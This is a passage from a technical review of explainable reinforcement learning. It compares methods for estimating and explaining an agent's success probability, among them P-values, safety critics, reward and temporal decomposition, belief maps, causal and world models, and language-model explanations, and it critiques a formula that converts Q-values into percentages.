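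The P-value is noisy because it forgets old attempts quickly. If the last move works nine times in ten, one failure takes its P-value from 0.90 to 0.63, and in the long run the P-value is typically off by about 13 points. A user who asks the same question on two days could get answers of 95% and 70% from a robot that hasn't changed. The published curves average 20 agents, which smooths out most of this noise. Lowering α to 0.05 cuts the typical error to about 5 points, but then the first move needs over 100 episodes without a failure before its P-value passes 90%. The agent could also reduce α with each attempt, which eventually removes the noise but gives early failures as much weight as recent ones. Cruz and colleagues use one learning rate for both the Q-values and the P-values, although each could have its own.

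A table entry that starts between 0 and 1 stays there, because each update moves it part of the way towards another number in that range. An image-based task needs a neural network in place of the table, and a network can output any number. The usual fix is to pass the output through a *sigmoid*, the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Portugal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Explainable Goal-Driven Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous Simulated Environment*, tried this in a car-racing game, where the state is three consecutive images and the agent has twelve actions. They first trained a second network with the success flag and no discount, but its outputs went outside the range 0 to 1. Adding a sigmoid kept the outputs in range, but they stuck at 0.6 throughout training. They don't explain why. One possible reason is that the car seldom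 finished a lap, so nearly every training target was the network's own output for the next state. Any constant output almost matches such targets, as with the robot that never leaves room 0.

Portugal and colleagues then put the reward and the discount factor back and kept the sigmoid. The output rose to about 0.75, which they interpret as a 75% probability of finishing the track. That interpretation is hard to justify because the reward depends on progress and the number of frames used, with a 50% bonus for accelerating without braking, so the network learned a Q-value squeezed between 0 and 1. The update also uses the highest output in the next state instead of the output for the action the agent takes, so the network's output describes a different policy from the agent's. They don't compare the 75% with the share of laps that the car completed.

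Deep reinforcement learning usually trains on *replayed* data, which the program samples at random from a store of past steps. Many of these steps come from older, less skilled versions of the agent. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) describe how this affects a network that predicts failure. If the agent once took a cautious step and then did something reckless, the network may learn that the cautious step is dangerous. The same fault in a network that predicts success would give a skilled robot a beginner's probability of success. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train their network on episodes in which the agent already avoids the actions that the network rates as too risky. Another solution is to replay the old state and action but let the current policy choose the next action a′.

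### Checking whether 80% means 80%

A set of predictions is *calibrated* if the actions given an 80% chance succeed 80% of the time, and likewise for every other figure. To check this, a developer stops the training, runs new episodes, and notes the P-value of an action in each along with the result. One action per episode is best, since all the actions in an episode share the same result. Here is an invented record of 200 episodes:

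| Predicted chance | Episodes | Successes | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| 50% | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| 80% | 120 | 108 | 90% |

This robot does better than it predicts in every row, as a robot with lagging P-values would. The average gap, weighted by the number of episodes, is 11 points. This average is called the *expected calibration error*. Small groups can show large gaps by chance, and only the last of the three rows has a 95% Wilson interval (83% to 94%) that excludes the prediction.

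The *Brier score* measures both calibration and how informative the predictions are. It is the average squared difference between each episode's prediction and its result (1 or 0), so lower is better. An 80% prediction scores 0.04 if the robot succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. The record above has a Brier score of 0.154. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard way of splitting this score in two. The first part, here 0.0125, is the average squared gap between predicted and actual rates. The second, 0.1415, comes from the uncertainty that remains within each group, and it shrinks as the predictions separate successes from failures. Changing the three groups' predictions to their actual success rates of 30%, 65% and 90% would reduce the first part to zero without affecting the second.

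An explanation needs more than calibrated predictions. The robot succeeded in 146 of the 200 episodes, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it predicted a 73% chance of success every time, whatever it was about to do. But its Brier score would be worse, at 0.197, and it couldn't use that prediction to explain to a user why one door was better than another.

A test like this also covers only the actions the robot chose. To check the figures behind a "why not?" answer, testers would again have to force the robot to take the action it rejected.

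Francis-Meretzki and colleagues apply the score at each moment of an episode, and show that the prediction with the lowest expected score is the policy's value function for success, which the P-value update is meant to learn. They tested the idea on *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The usual way to train a success predictor for such a model is to label every moment of a successful episode 1 and every moment of a failed one 0. Bootstrapping from the next prediction, as a P-value does, gave lower Brier scores than this labelling with several models, on simulated and real-robot data. This is much better evidence than the car-racing test that the method works at scale.

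### Predicting failure to keep robots safe

Safety researchers had already been learning a similar quantity, the chance of failure. A *safety critic* estimates how likely the agent is to fall, drop something or otherwise fail badly if it takes an action and then follows its policy. Srinivasan and colleagues train one towards this target:

c + (1 − c) γ F(s′,a′)

F is the estimated chance of failure, and c is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. The factor 1 − c leaves out everything after a failure, just as giving a final state a value of zero does for P-values. *Recovery RL* (2020) uses the same formula. Srinivasan and colleagues' agent rules out any action whose F is above a set limit and chooses among the rest. It first learns the critic where failures do little harm, then uses it while learning new tasks. In simulated navigation, four-legged walking and handling objects with a five-fingered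 hand, the agent had far fewer accidents than the comparison methods.

Such a critic can work well for preventing unsafe actions but still give a user the wrong number. The discount makes distant dangers look smaller, so with γ at 0.9, a certain fall ten steps ahead has an F of only 0.35. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) deliberately overestimates the chance of failure so that the agent explores carefully. *EigenSafe* (2025) argues that safety critics generally aren't calibrated to the real probability of staying safe, which can also make agents needlessly cautious. Subtracting the chance of failure from 100% doesn't always give the chance of success either, because a walking robot can stand still until time runs out, without falling or reaching its destination.

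Recent critics produce estimates closer to something a robot could report. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, predict whether a four-legged robot will stay up for a fixed number of steps, which is easier to put into words than a discounted risk. However, they combine several critics cautiously, so the final estimate is deliberately pessimistic.

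*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) uses one network to estimate both the risk of an action and how much evidence supports that estimate. If there is too much risk or too little evidence, a second policy takes over and steers the robot towards safety. In two simulated tasks and on a real arm inserting a USB plug, this led to 13% to 57% fewer unsafe events than earlier recovery methods. An explanation could also use the evidence estimate to distinguish "this will probably fail" from "I have hardly ever tried this".

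To keep their risk estimate between 0 and 1, Shithil and Liu train the network on log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and convert its output back with a sigmoid. The network therefore learns the average log-odds, which generally don't convert back to the average probability. Suppose an action leads straight to a violation one time in ten, and the training target is 0.999 when it does and 0.001 when it doesn't. The average log-odds then convert back to a risk of 0.4% instead of 10%. They set their safety threshold on separate data, which can compensate for this when the robot decides whether to act, but a user told the risk was 0.4% would be badly misled. Training the sigmoid output directly on the squared error of the probability avoids the problem.

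### Success predictors for robots in use

The newest predictors estimate success directly, mostly so that a robot can ask for help in time. The strength of a model's preference for its next movement is a poor guide to success. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned from people who opened and closed the gripper at random while it was empty. The robot's model has no strong preference for opening or closing the empty gripper, but the choice makes no difference to the task.

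In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) instead measure how closely the current situation resembles successful demonstrations at the same stage of the task. The stage matters because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the lift. They randomly label moments in the demonstrations +1 or −1 and train a small network to predict the labels. Where there are many similar moments, the labels average out and the network's output is close to zero, but where there are few, the output stays further from zero. They then use attempts with known results to fit a curve that converts this output into a probability of success. An expert took over when the probability dropped too low, and more tasks succeeded than without help.

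This probability describes the attempt in progress and falls when something goes wrong. It doesn't compare the action the robot took with one it rejected, so it can't be used to answer "why not?" as a P-value can. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues' predictor can score alternatives. When they used it to choose among actions proposed by OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, the success rate on a standard set of simulated tasks rose by 15%.

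*CalVLA* (2026) trains the model's own action probabilities to reflect whether the attempt will succeed, and tests whether they rank successes above failures. Ranking is enough to decide which attempts to interrupt, but not to tell a user how likely an attempt is to succeed. A predictor that gave 60% to every success and 55% to every failure would rank them perfectly, but a user who heard "55%" would expect the robot to succeed more often than not, when in fact every attempt given that number failed.

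## Learning to predict rewards, outcomes and future states

Actions with the same probability of success can have different effects. For example, two routes to the table may each succeed 85% of the time, although one is slow and the other scrapes the furniture. With more training, an agent can learn to predict how much reward of each kind an action will bring, when the reward will arrive, or which states the agent will pass through. Some agents also learn a model of their surroundings and can show the user a simulated future. These predictions explain more than a success probability alone, but an extra model may not match the policy that chose the action.

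### One Q-value for each kind of reward

An agent in a racing game may gain reward for progress and lose it for crashing. If it swerves, its Q-value doesn't show whether it was heading for the finish or avoiding an obstacle, because the designer added the two kinds of reward together. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) give this example in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* and propose keeping the kinds apart. Their agent learns a separate Q-value, Q_c(s,a), for each kind of reward c, and takes the action with the highest total:

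Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

To explain why the agent preferred one action to another, the program subtracts their Q-values kind by kind. Here are invented figures for a household robot that is fetching a cup and can go left or right:

| Kind of reward | Left | Right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering the cup | 8.0 | 6.5 | +1.5 |
| Collisions | −1.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 |
| Scratched floor | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
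| Battery use | −3.0 | −0.9 | −2.1 |
| Noise | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1.6 | +1.4 |

The user can see the last column as a bar chart, which Juozapaitis and colleagues call a *reward difference explanation*. The video game Dota 2 has more than ten kinds of reward, and a chart of them all could overwhelm her. They therefore define a shorter version, the *minimal sufficient explanation*, which the program works out as follows:

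1. It adds up the disadvantages of going left: 2.1 + 0.3 = 2.4.
2. It adds up the advantages, largest first, until they exceed 2.4. Collisions alone give 2.0, and delivery brings the total to 3.5.
3. It leaves out the smaller of these two advantages, which takes the total back to 2.0, and looks for the fewest disadvantages that exceed this. Battery use, at 2.1, is enough.

Step 3 shows that the explanation needs both advantages, because without the delivery, the extra battery use would outweigh the reduction in collision losses. The robot could leave out the floor and the noise and say, "I went left because I expect to lose less through collisions and gain more from the delivery, although it takes more battery."

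These figures are still amounts of reward, so they have some of the faults of a Q-value. An advantage of 1.5 on delivery could mean that the robot is more likely to deliver the cup or will deliver it sooner. The method also needs a reward that divides into kinds a user would recognise, and a game that rewards only winning does not have one.

The agent acts on the total of these Q-values, so no second model can contradict its choice. The individual parts can still be wrong, depending on how the agent learns them. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three methods, all of which move Q_c(s,a) towards r_c + γ Q_c(s′,a′) but use a different next action a′:

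- HRA, an earlier method for speeding up learning, uses the best next action for each kind of reward separately.
- drSARSA uses the action the agent takes next, including exploratory ones.
- drQ uses the next action with the highest total, which is the one a trained agent would take.

The HRA agent failed in CliffWorld, a small grid with gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs. In the cell directly below a treasure worth 15, it kept walking into the wall on its right until the episode ended, although going up would have won the treasure and finished the episode. The agent had separate Q-values for treasure and gold. Its treasure estimate assumed it could hit the wall and then collect the treasure with little loss, while its gold estimate assumed it could hit the wall and then fetch the gold. The total counted both rewards, even though the two estimates assumed different next moves.

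Like P-values, drSARSA's parts reflect the mistakes the agent makes while exploring. Exploring less during training doesn't solve this, because the agent needs to try the rejected actions to learn accurate values for them. For drQ, Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that every part converges to its correct value, as long as the agent uses a table and keeps trying every action in every state. They have no such proof for neural networks. In CliffWorld, where they could calculate the correct values, the network versions of drQ and drSARSA came very close to them, while HRA's values remained far from correct.

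The later paper *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* pairs reward decomposition with clips of important moments, using HRA to learn the parts. In a driving task, HRA learned about as well as an agent with undivided rewards, but an agent can drive well and still have misleading parts. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the method to *actor-critic* agents, mainly to help developers find out why learning fails. These agents choose actions with a policy network separate from their value estimates, so the parts can point to a different action from the one the agent takes. A 2026 survey, *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer*, lists reward decomposition among current methods and describes a version that draws the Q-values for each subtask as a heat map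 over the environment.

### When the reward will arrive

In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) divide the Q-value by time. Their example is a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ at 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. The divided values explain the difference:

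| Steps from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes earn 4 points, but the drone goes down because the coins arrive sooner. Dividing the reward into coins and treasure would not have shown that timing was the reason.

The method replaces the network's single output for each action with N + 1 outputs, one for each of the next N steps and one for everything later. During training, the first output moves towards the reward the agent has just received. The second moves towards the discounted first output for the next state, because a reward two steps away now will be one step away after the next move. The later outputs follow the same pattern. Towers and colleagues found that training only the sum of the outputs didn't make the individual outputs correct. The network can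 look further ahead without more outputs by predicting rewards for groups of steps, so six outputs of five steps each cover the next 30.

They tested this on *DQN* agents, which use a neural network to estimate Q-values, in three Atari video games. They retrained existing agents instead of starting from scratch, and the new agents scored nearly as well as the old ones. Training completed about 10% fewer steps per second, partly because the old agent had to run alongside the new one as its teacher.

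For each action, the user sees a graph of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps. In Space Invaders, the graph for one scene has a peak every eight or nine steps, since the player can shoot only periodically. The first two peaks are sharp, and the later ones spread over several steps because their timing is less certain. If every reward is 0 or 1, the height at each step (with the discount removed) is the probability of a reward at that step, which a layperson could understand. In Seaquest, firing brings a reward sooner than doing nothing, but after that the graphs for the two actions are almost the same. A user would learn from the graphs that waiting merely delays the shot, whereas from two Q-values she would learn only that firing is slightly better.

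The agent chooses by adding up these outputs, so the graph is based on the numbers it uses to decide. However, the graph explains the retrained agent and may not explain the original one. Towers and colleagues show that the two agents' total Q-values became similar, but errors at different steps can cancel out in the total. Comparing each predicted reward with the one the agent later received would test the individual predictions.

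*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) is a follow-up by other researchers. Its method learns the expected outcome at each future step for both the best action and the rejected ones, so that the user can compare them.

### Maps of the states ahead

A graph of rewards doesn't show where the agent expects to go. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, train what they call a *belief map* for every state and action. It lists how often the agent expects to pass through each other state and what it expects to do there, with later visits discounted. The update copies the one for Q-values:

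H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α [ 1(s,a) + γ H(s′,a′) − H(s,a) ]

H(s,a) is the whole map for action a in state s. The term 1(s,a) takes the place of the reward in the Q-value update and adds one visit to the current state and action. The action with the highest Q-value in the next state is a′.

In the six rooms, with γ at 0.9, the flawless robot's map for going left from room 0 has three entries: 1 for going left in room 0, 0.9 for moving on from room 1 and 0.81 for taking the door to the table from room 3. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, which is the Q-value. Yau and colleagues prove that, in tabular learning, the map matches the Q-values it explains at every point in training, as long as both start at zero.

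They also prove that no program can work out the expected states from a learned Q-value. Suppose both doors of room 0 are worth 0.81. Room 0 then has a value of 0.81 whichever door the robot is going to take, so the robot's future can't be worked out from that value. The agent therefore has to learn the map while it learns the Q-values.

Running a trained agent in a simulator shows where it goes but may not reveal what it learned. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent badly, on a small, fixed set of past games. Its map showed that it stopped taking cards too early because it overestimated its chance of going over 21. A simulation would have shown how often the agent really goes over 21, which doesn't explain its caution.

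To answer a "why not?" question, the program subtracts one action's map from the other's. In one state, a simulated taxi's best and second-best actions turned out to begin different but equally good routes. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

The main obstacle is the size of the table. The taxi problem has 500 states and six actions, or 3,000 state-action pairs, so a full table with a map for every pair would need nine million entries. Yau and colleagues also trained networks to produce the maps, but the guarantee doesn't apply to these, and they warn that a user could attribute the wrong intention to an agent. For larger problems, they suggest predicting concepts instead of states. For example, a chess program could predict that a move will lead to a pinned knight.

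### Causal models for "why?" and "why not?"

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) adds a model of cause and effect, which a map of future states doesn't provide. Its main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine state variables.

Someone who knows the game draws a graph showing which variables affect which others, and labels each arrow with an action. For example, building a supply depot raises the number of depots, and having depots and barracks allows the agent to train more units, which destroy enemy units and buildings. The program then learns the size of each effect during training by fitting an equation to recorded moves. A move that builds a depot updates only the equation for depots.

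To answer "why?", the program follows the arrows from the action to the goal and reports only the first and last links. To answer "why not?", it traces both actions this way, uses the equations to estimate the conditions under which the rejected action would have been best, and reports what differs. In the published example, a user asks why the agent didn't build barracks. The agent has one depot, and the model calculates that three would be the right number for building barracks. A template turns this into the answer that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

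That answer leaves out the most useful part, which is why the agent didn't build barracks. They lead to the same goal, so the user may still wonder. The agent could have explained, "I have only one depot, and I'd want three before building barracks."

The causal model is separate from the policy, so its predictions can differ from what the agent does. Madumal and colleagues measured this by using the model's equations to predict the agent's next action. With the best type of equation for each task, they were right 95% of the time in StarCraft II, 86% when balancing a pole on a cart, 74% for a taxi and 57% for a two-legged walker, whose continuous actions the model can't handle accurately. Even a model that predicts every action correctly may give the wrong reason, because it describes how actions affect the world, and the agent may have learned to choose the same actions from some other cue.

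Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that their method's need for a causal graph in advance is a weakness. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) address this in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, where the program learns both the graph and the equations. They report that the model is accurate enough to help train the agent. Using the same model for training and explanation connects the explanation more closely to the agent's behaviour, but any false cause in the model can affect both. *CausalXRL* (2026) continues the work on causal graphs.

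### Imagined futures and altered pasts

Some agents learn a *world model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and use it to practise without acting in the real environment. In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning through Introspective Explanations*, Wenninghoff (2024) proposes showing users the future states that such an agent predicts. The policy picks an action, the world model predicts the resulting state, and these steps repeat until the model predicts that the agent has reached its goal. The user, in this case a developer, sees the predicted states as pictures and can check whether the agent is pursuing the intended goal.

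This comparison groups Wenninghoff's proposal with the learning-based methods. He calls its explanations introspective because they use only the agent's own components. That is fair for his prototype, whose agent, DreamerV3, already has a world model. But the introspection-based method of Cruz and colleagues needs only a Q-value, and their robot would have to learn a model of the rooms before it could simulate future states.

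The actions in the imagined sequence come from the agent's real policy, but the imagined surroundings may be wrong. Errors also build up with each step. If each predicted step has a 2% chance of getting an important detail wrong, a 30-step sequence has only a 55% chance of being right throughout. In the prototype, the pictures were blurred and measured only 64 × 64 pixels. When the agent walked in a circle in an imagined sequence, the place it returned to had changed, which is a serious problem for explaining a route through a maze. Wenninghoff had not yet tested the explanations with users.

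An imagined future still may not show a user how to get the behaviour she wants. A user who can't retrain a robot may be able to change its surroundings. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) therefore generate a picture of how the world should have looked for the agent to do what the user expected. In their example, a warehouse robot ignores a pallet because of its colour. The user could see a picture with a pallet of another colour and change the pallet.

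One approach adds a *reverse world model* to DreamerV3. The user names the action they wanted the agent to take, which implies the state it should have led to. The reverse model uses that action and later state to predict the state before them. It trains alongside the ordinary world model on the same recorded experience, but with the order of events reversed.

The test agents had to make coffee in a small game world from ingredients such as lava and fresh milk. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in a world that never changed, so that it would fail when they moved, blocked or removed an object. People who saw the generated pictures found the cause of a failure more often than people who didn't.

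These agents were an easy case, because each had learned only one arrangement of the world. A more adaptable agent might take the same action in many situations, and the reverse model would have to choose one of those situations or blend several. The reverse model also learns which states came before an action in the training data, where some actions were exploratory or came from an earlier policy, so the current agent might not take the desired action in the state shown. A program could check this by giving the generated state to the policy and discarding the picture if the agent chose a different action.

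### Putting a policy into words

Most of these methods produce charts, maps or pictures, which laypeople may find hard to read. Language models can describe them in sentences and let users ask questions in ordinary words. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) gives a language model access to a robot's divided Q-values for this purpose.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a more complete system, *TalkToAgent*, and tested it on an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. One language model reads the question and chooses a suitable tool. The tool may measure which state variables influenced the action, divide the expected reward by kind and by time, or simulate an alternative. A second language model describes the result in words. To divide the reward, a third model rewrites the reward function to return each part separately,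 a fourth checks the new code, and a fifth helps correct errors. The system then runs the agent in a simulator and adds up each part. This avoids retraining the agent but requires an accurate simulator, which isn't always available.

Users can also ask what would have happened if the agent had been more "conservative" or "aggressive". The program translates the word into a number α and changes the agent's recorded actions to match:

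new action = previous new action + α × (agent's action − previous new action)

If the agent raises a pump from 4 volts to 6, an α of 0.5 halves the increase, giving 5 volts, and an α of 1.5 gives 7. Because the alternative is a modified copy of the agent's actions, it can't react to the water levels it causes the way a truly cautious controller would.

With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the system matched questions to the right tool 96.7% of the time. This figure doesn't measure whether the sentences it then wrote were correct.

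A fluent explanation can come from the agent's figures or from a guess about its behaviour. Suppose the household robot goes left to avoid collisions. If a template fills in the two largest differences from its divided Q-values, the explanation changes whenever those values change. A language model that knows only that the robot went left might write that the right-hand corridor looked crowded. It could write the same thing about another robot that went left to save battery. One way to test an explanation is to keep the action the same, change the values behind it, and see whether the explanation changes. If it doesn't, it is a plausible guess that doesn't depend on those values.

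Real data about an agent can reduce how much a language model invents when explaining the agent's actions, but doesn't prevent invention. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) compares explanations written with different information about an agent. Language models invented far less when they received a *decision path*, a chain of conditions leading to the action. When they received states instead, they sometimes invented more than with no information about the agent's behaviour, apparently because models make fewer claims without such information. The amount of invention had no significant correlation with how well the models predicted the agent's actions. Users therefore can't conclude that the reasons in an explanation are true because it helps them predict the agent.

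Developers can check a written explanation against data before a user sees it. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) extracts rules from the explanation and tests how well they fit data collected from the agent. If the explanation claims that a robot goes left whenever its battery is full, developers can use the robot's recorded behaviour to confirm or refute the claim. A rule that fits the data may still not be the reason for the behaviour, just as a causal model may predict the right action without capturing why the agent chose it.

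Language models have similar trouble explaining their own answers. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the concepts that most affected a model's answer with those mentioned in its explanation, and finds that explanations can be plausible but unfaithful, which can make users overconfident. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit such explanations, partly because a model's explanation can change from run to run, so a single output isn't conclusive. A language model describing a separate robot also lacks access to the robot's calculations unless someone supplies them. A safer design would use the language model to interpret the user's question and a template to provide the figures and reasons in the answer.

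## Converting Q-values into a success probability

The introspection-based method takes a Q-value that the agent already holds, divides it by the full-success reward R, and converts the ratio into a percentage with a fixed formula. It doesn't need the extra tables required to count outcomes or the extra training required to learn P-values. The agent can do the calculation for any action whenever a user asks, and the extra memory it needs stays the same however large the task is. Cruz and colleagues build the formula in two stages, first converting the Q-value into a distance and then the distance into a chance of success.

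### From a Q-value to a distance

The first stage assumes a simplified task in which the agent receives R when it reaches the goal and no other reward. If the reward is n steps away, discounting multiplies it by γ n times:

Q ≈ R γⁿ

Solving this for n gives the estimated distance:

n ≈ log_γ(Q/R) = ln(Q/R) / ln γ

For the flawless robot in room 0, the Q-value is 0.81, γ is 0.9 and R is 1. This gives n = 2, which is correct.

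This algebra is exact when the agent is certain to reach the goal in a fixed number of moves, but most Q-values are averages over good and bad outcomes. In one of the published examples, going right from room 0 has a Q-value of 0.621, which converts to a distance of 4.5 steps. The table is no further away than it was for the flawless robot, so the extra 2.5 steps must come from mistakes, wasted turns or incomplete learning, all of which lower the Q-value just as distance does. In the first episodes of training, the estimated distance was over 50 moves, though the robot can reach the table in three.

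### From a distance to a percentage

The second stage converts the distance into a success probability:

success probability ≈ (1 − σ) × (½ log₁₀(Q/R) + 1)

Any result below 0 becomes 0, and any result above 1 becomes 1. The slip rate σ is 0 if every action leads where it should. For the Q-value of 0.621, with R at 1 and no slips, the calculation is:

1. The base-10 logarithm of 0.621 is −0.207.
2. Half of that is −0.103.
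3. Adding 1 gives 0.897, or 89.7%.

This is the percentage that Cruz and colleagues showed to members of the public in 2022.

The formula still depends on the distance n, although n no longer appears in it. Cruz and colleagues divide n by 2 log_γ 10, which changes the base of the logarithm from γ to 10 and halves the result. With γ at 0.9, this is the same as computing 1 − n/43.7. The success probability therefore falls linearly as the estimated distance grows.

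The first stage doesn't imply such a line, because a goal can be far away but certain to be reached, or close but unlikely to be. Cruz and colleagues chose base 10 to make the curve resemble the results of the other two methods, then halved and shifted it to bring it into a plausible range for probabilities. *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios* gives the same reason for the shift. Adding 1 is the least arbitrary of these choices, since it makes the result 100% when the Q-value equals R.

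Half of a base-10 logarithm is a base-100 logarithm, so the shape of the curve depends on one chosen number, the base. With a base of 100, an action scores 0% once its Q-value has fallen to a hundredth of R, and a Q-value of 0.621 becomes 89.7%. A base of 10 would have given 79.3%, and a base of 1,000 would have given 93.1%. Cruz and colleagues' only argument for 100 over these alternatives is that the resulting curve fits the other methods' curves.

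At least one published percentage doesn't follow from the formula. In one example, the robot's first move in the rooms has a Q-value of 0.744 and a reported 95.8% chance of reaching the table, but the formula gives 93.6%. Averaging over several agents can't explain the difference, because the curve flattens as Q-values rise, so the average of the agents' percentages would be below 93.6%. No accurate Q-value could produce 95.8% here, since the highest possible Q-value in room 0 is 0.81, which converts to 95.4%. The 2020 paper attributes the 95.8% to the introspection-based method, but the 2022 paper says that its percentages came from both that method and counting, so the 95.8% may have come from counting.

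### Long but safe routes

The simplest way to test the formula is to apply it to cases where the true chance of success is known. The results below are arithmetic, not experimental findings. They assume accurate Q-values, a reward of 1 and no slips. In the first test, the agent is certain to reach the goal and only the distance varies:

| Steps of delay | Q-value, γ = 0.9 | Formula | Q-value, γ = 0.99 | Formula |
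|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.810 | 95.4% | 0.980 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 0.349 | 77.1% | 0.904 | 97.8% |
| 20 | 0.122 | 54.2% | 0.818 | 95.6% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0% | 0.605 | 89.1% |

Every percentage in this table should be 100%. With γ at 0.9, each step of delay lowers the result by 2.3 percentage points, so it reaches zero at about 44 steps. A robot at the start of a safe 50-step corridor would therefore report a 0% chance of reaching the other end. If its designer had set γ to 0.99, the same robot would report 89%. A user could not tell that the difference comes from a training setting.

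The cut at zero also discards information in the Q-value. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that, for a given policy, the discounted and undiscounted values of reaching a safe set of states before a forbidden one are positive in the same cases. Discounting shrinks the value of a distant success but never makes it zero. A Q-value of 0.005 therefore still shows that success is possible, but the formula converts it to 0%, the same result as for an action that always fails.

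Tasks with several rewards don't fit the first stage either. The arm earns a total reward of 3 for a perfect run at the sorting table, most of it before the last object. If it sorts an object every third step for 18 steps and γ is 0.9, its Q-value at the start is 1.12. Dividing by 3 and applying the formula gives a success probability of 79%, although this arm never fails.

### Short but risky actions

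In the second test, the agent takes one step that either reaches the goal or ends the episode with no reward. There is no delay, so the Q-value is the chance of success multiplied by R. Dividing by R would give the correct probability, but the formula then takes a logarithm, which turns a 10% chance into 50% and a 50% chance into 85%. The overestimate is largest for an action that works 22% of the time, which the formula puts at 67%. A user told that a risky action has an 85% chance of success may let the robot go ahead, when she would have stopped it if she had known the true chance was 50%.

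The formula is therefore too low for long, safe routes and too high for short, risky ones. In between, the two errors can cancel out, which may be why it looked right in the six rooms. Suppose that a robot goes left from room 0 and either reaches the table on its third move or leaves by an exit on its second. If its chance of success is p, its Q-value is 0.81p − 0.9(1 − p), because an exit brings a penalty of 1. The table shows what the formula gives with this penalty and without it:

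| True success rate | Q-value with penalty | Formula with penalty | Formula without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.810 | 95% | 95% |
| 90% | 0.639 | 90% | 93% |
| 80% | 0.468 | 84% | 91% |
| 70% | 0.297 | 74% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.126 | 55% | 84% |

With the penalty, the formula is never more than five percentage points off. But this accuracy depends on a short route and a penalty the same size as the reward. If the designer removed the penalty and the robot behaved the same way, the formula would put a 60% chance of success at 84%. Even with the penalty, the formula fails once the true success rate falls to 50%, because the Q-value is then slightly below zero and has no logarithm. This problem needs a separate fix.

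The formula also magnifies errors in small Q-values. If the estimate for an action changes from 0.02 to 0.04 during training, its success probability rises from 15% to 30%, while a change from 0.80 to 0.82 adds only half a percentage point. Low Q-values often belong to actions the agent has rarely tried, so the percentages used to answer "why not?" questions are likely to be the least stable.

### Why no better formula would work

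Changing the constants wouldn't solve the problem. With γ at 0.9, a guaranteed success after seven steps of delay has the same Q-value, 0.478, as a one-step attempt that succeeds 47.8% of the time. The formula gives 84% for both, and any other formula that used only Q, R and γ would also give both the same percentage.

The missing quantity is the length of the successful attempts. Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem and their co-authors write the discounted value of a goal exactly, in an appendix to their paper on *C-learning*, a method for agents that pursue many goals. In Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues (2020), in *C-Learning*, the value is the average of γ^(T−1), where T is the number of steps to the goal and a failed attempt counts as zero. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two parts of this average. Their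 subject is language models that reach correct answers in fewer steps, but the mathematics applies to any task with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. When γ is close to 1, the value is approximately

p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

where p is the probability of success and L is the average length of a successful attempt. For example, if an agent succeeds 90% of the time, always in 11 steps, and γ is 0.99, this gives 0.81. The exact value is 0.814. An agent that also knew the length could divide 0.814 by 0.99¹⁰ and recover the 90%. The introspection-based formula gives 95.5%.

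An agent could learn the length in another table or count it from past episodes, but either would need the extra training or memory that introspection was meant to avoid. If the agent did the extra learning, it might as well learn the success probability directly.

If discounting represents an imaginary risk that the episode stops at random, as Sutton and colleagues suggest, Q/R is already the probability of reaching the goal before that happens. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) interprets discounting in the same way. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) applies the idea to a problem with a fatal outcome, where maximising the discounted value means maximising the chance of reaching the target before either extinction or a random stopping time.

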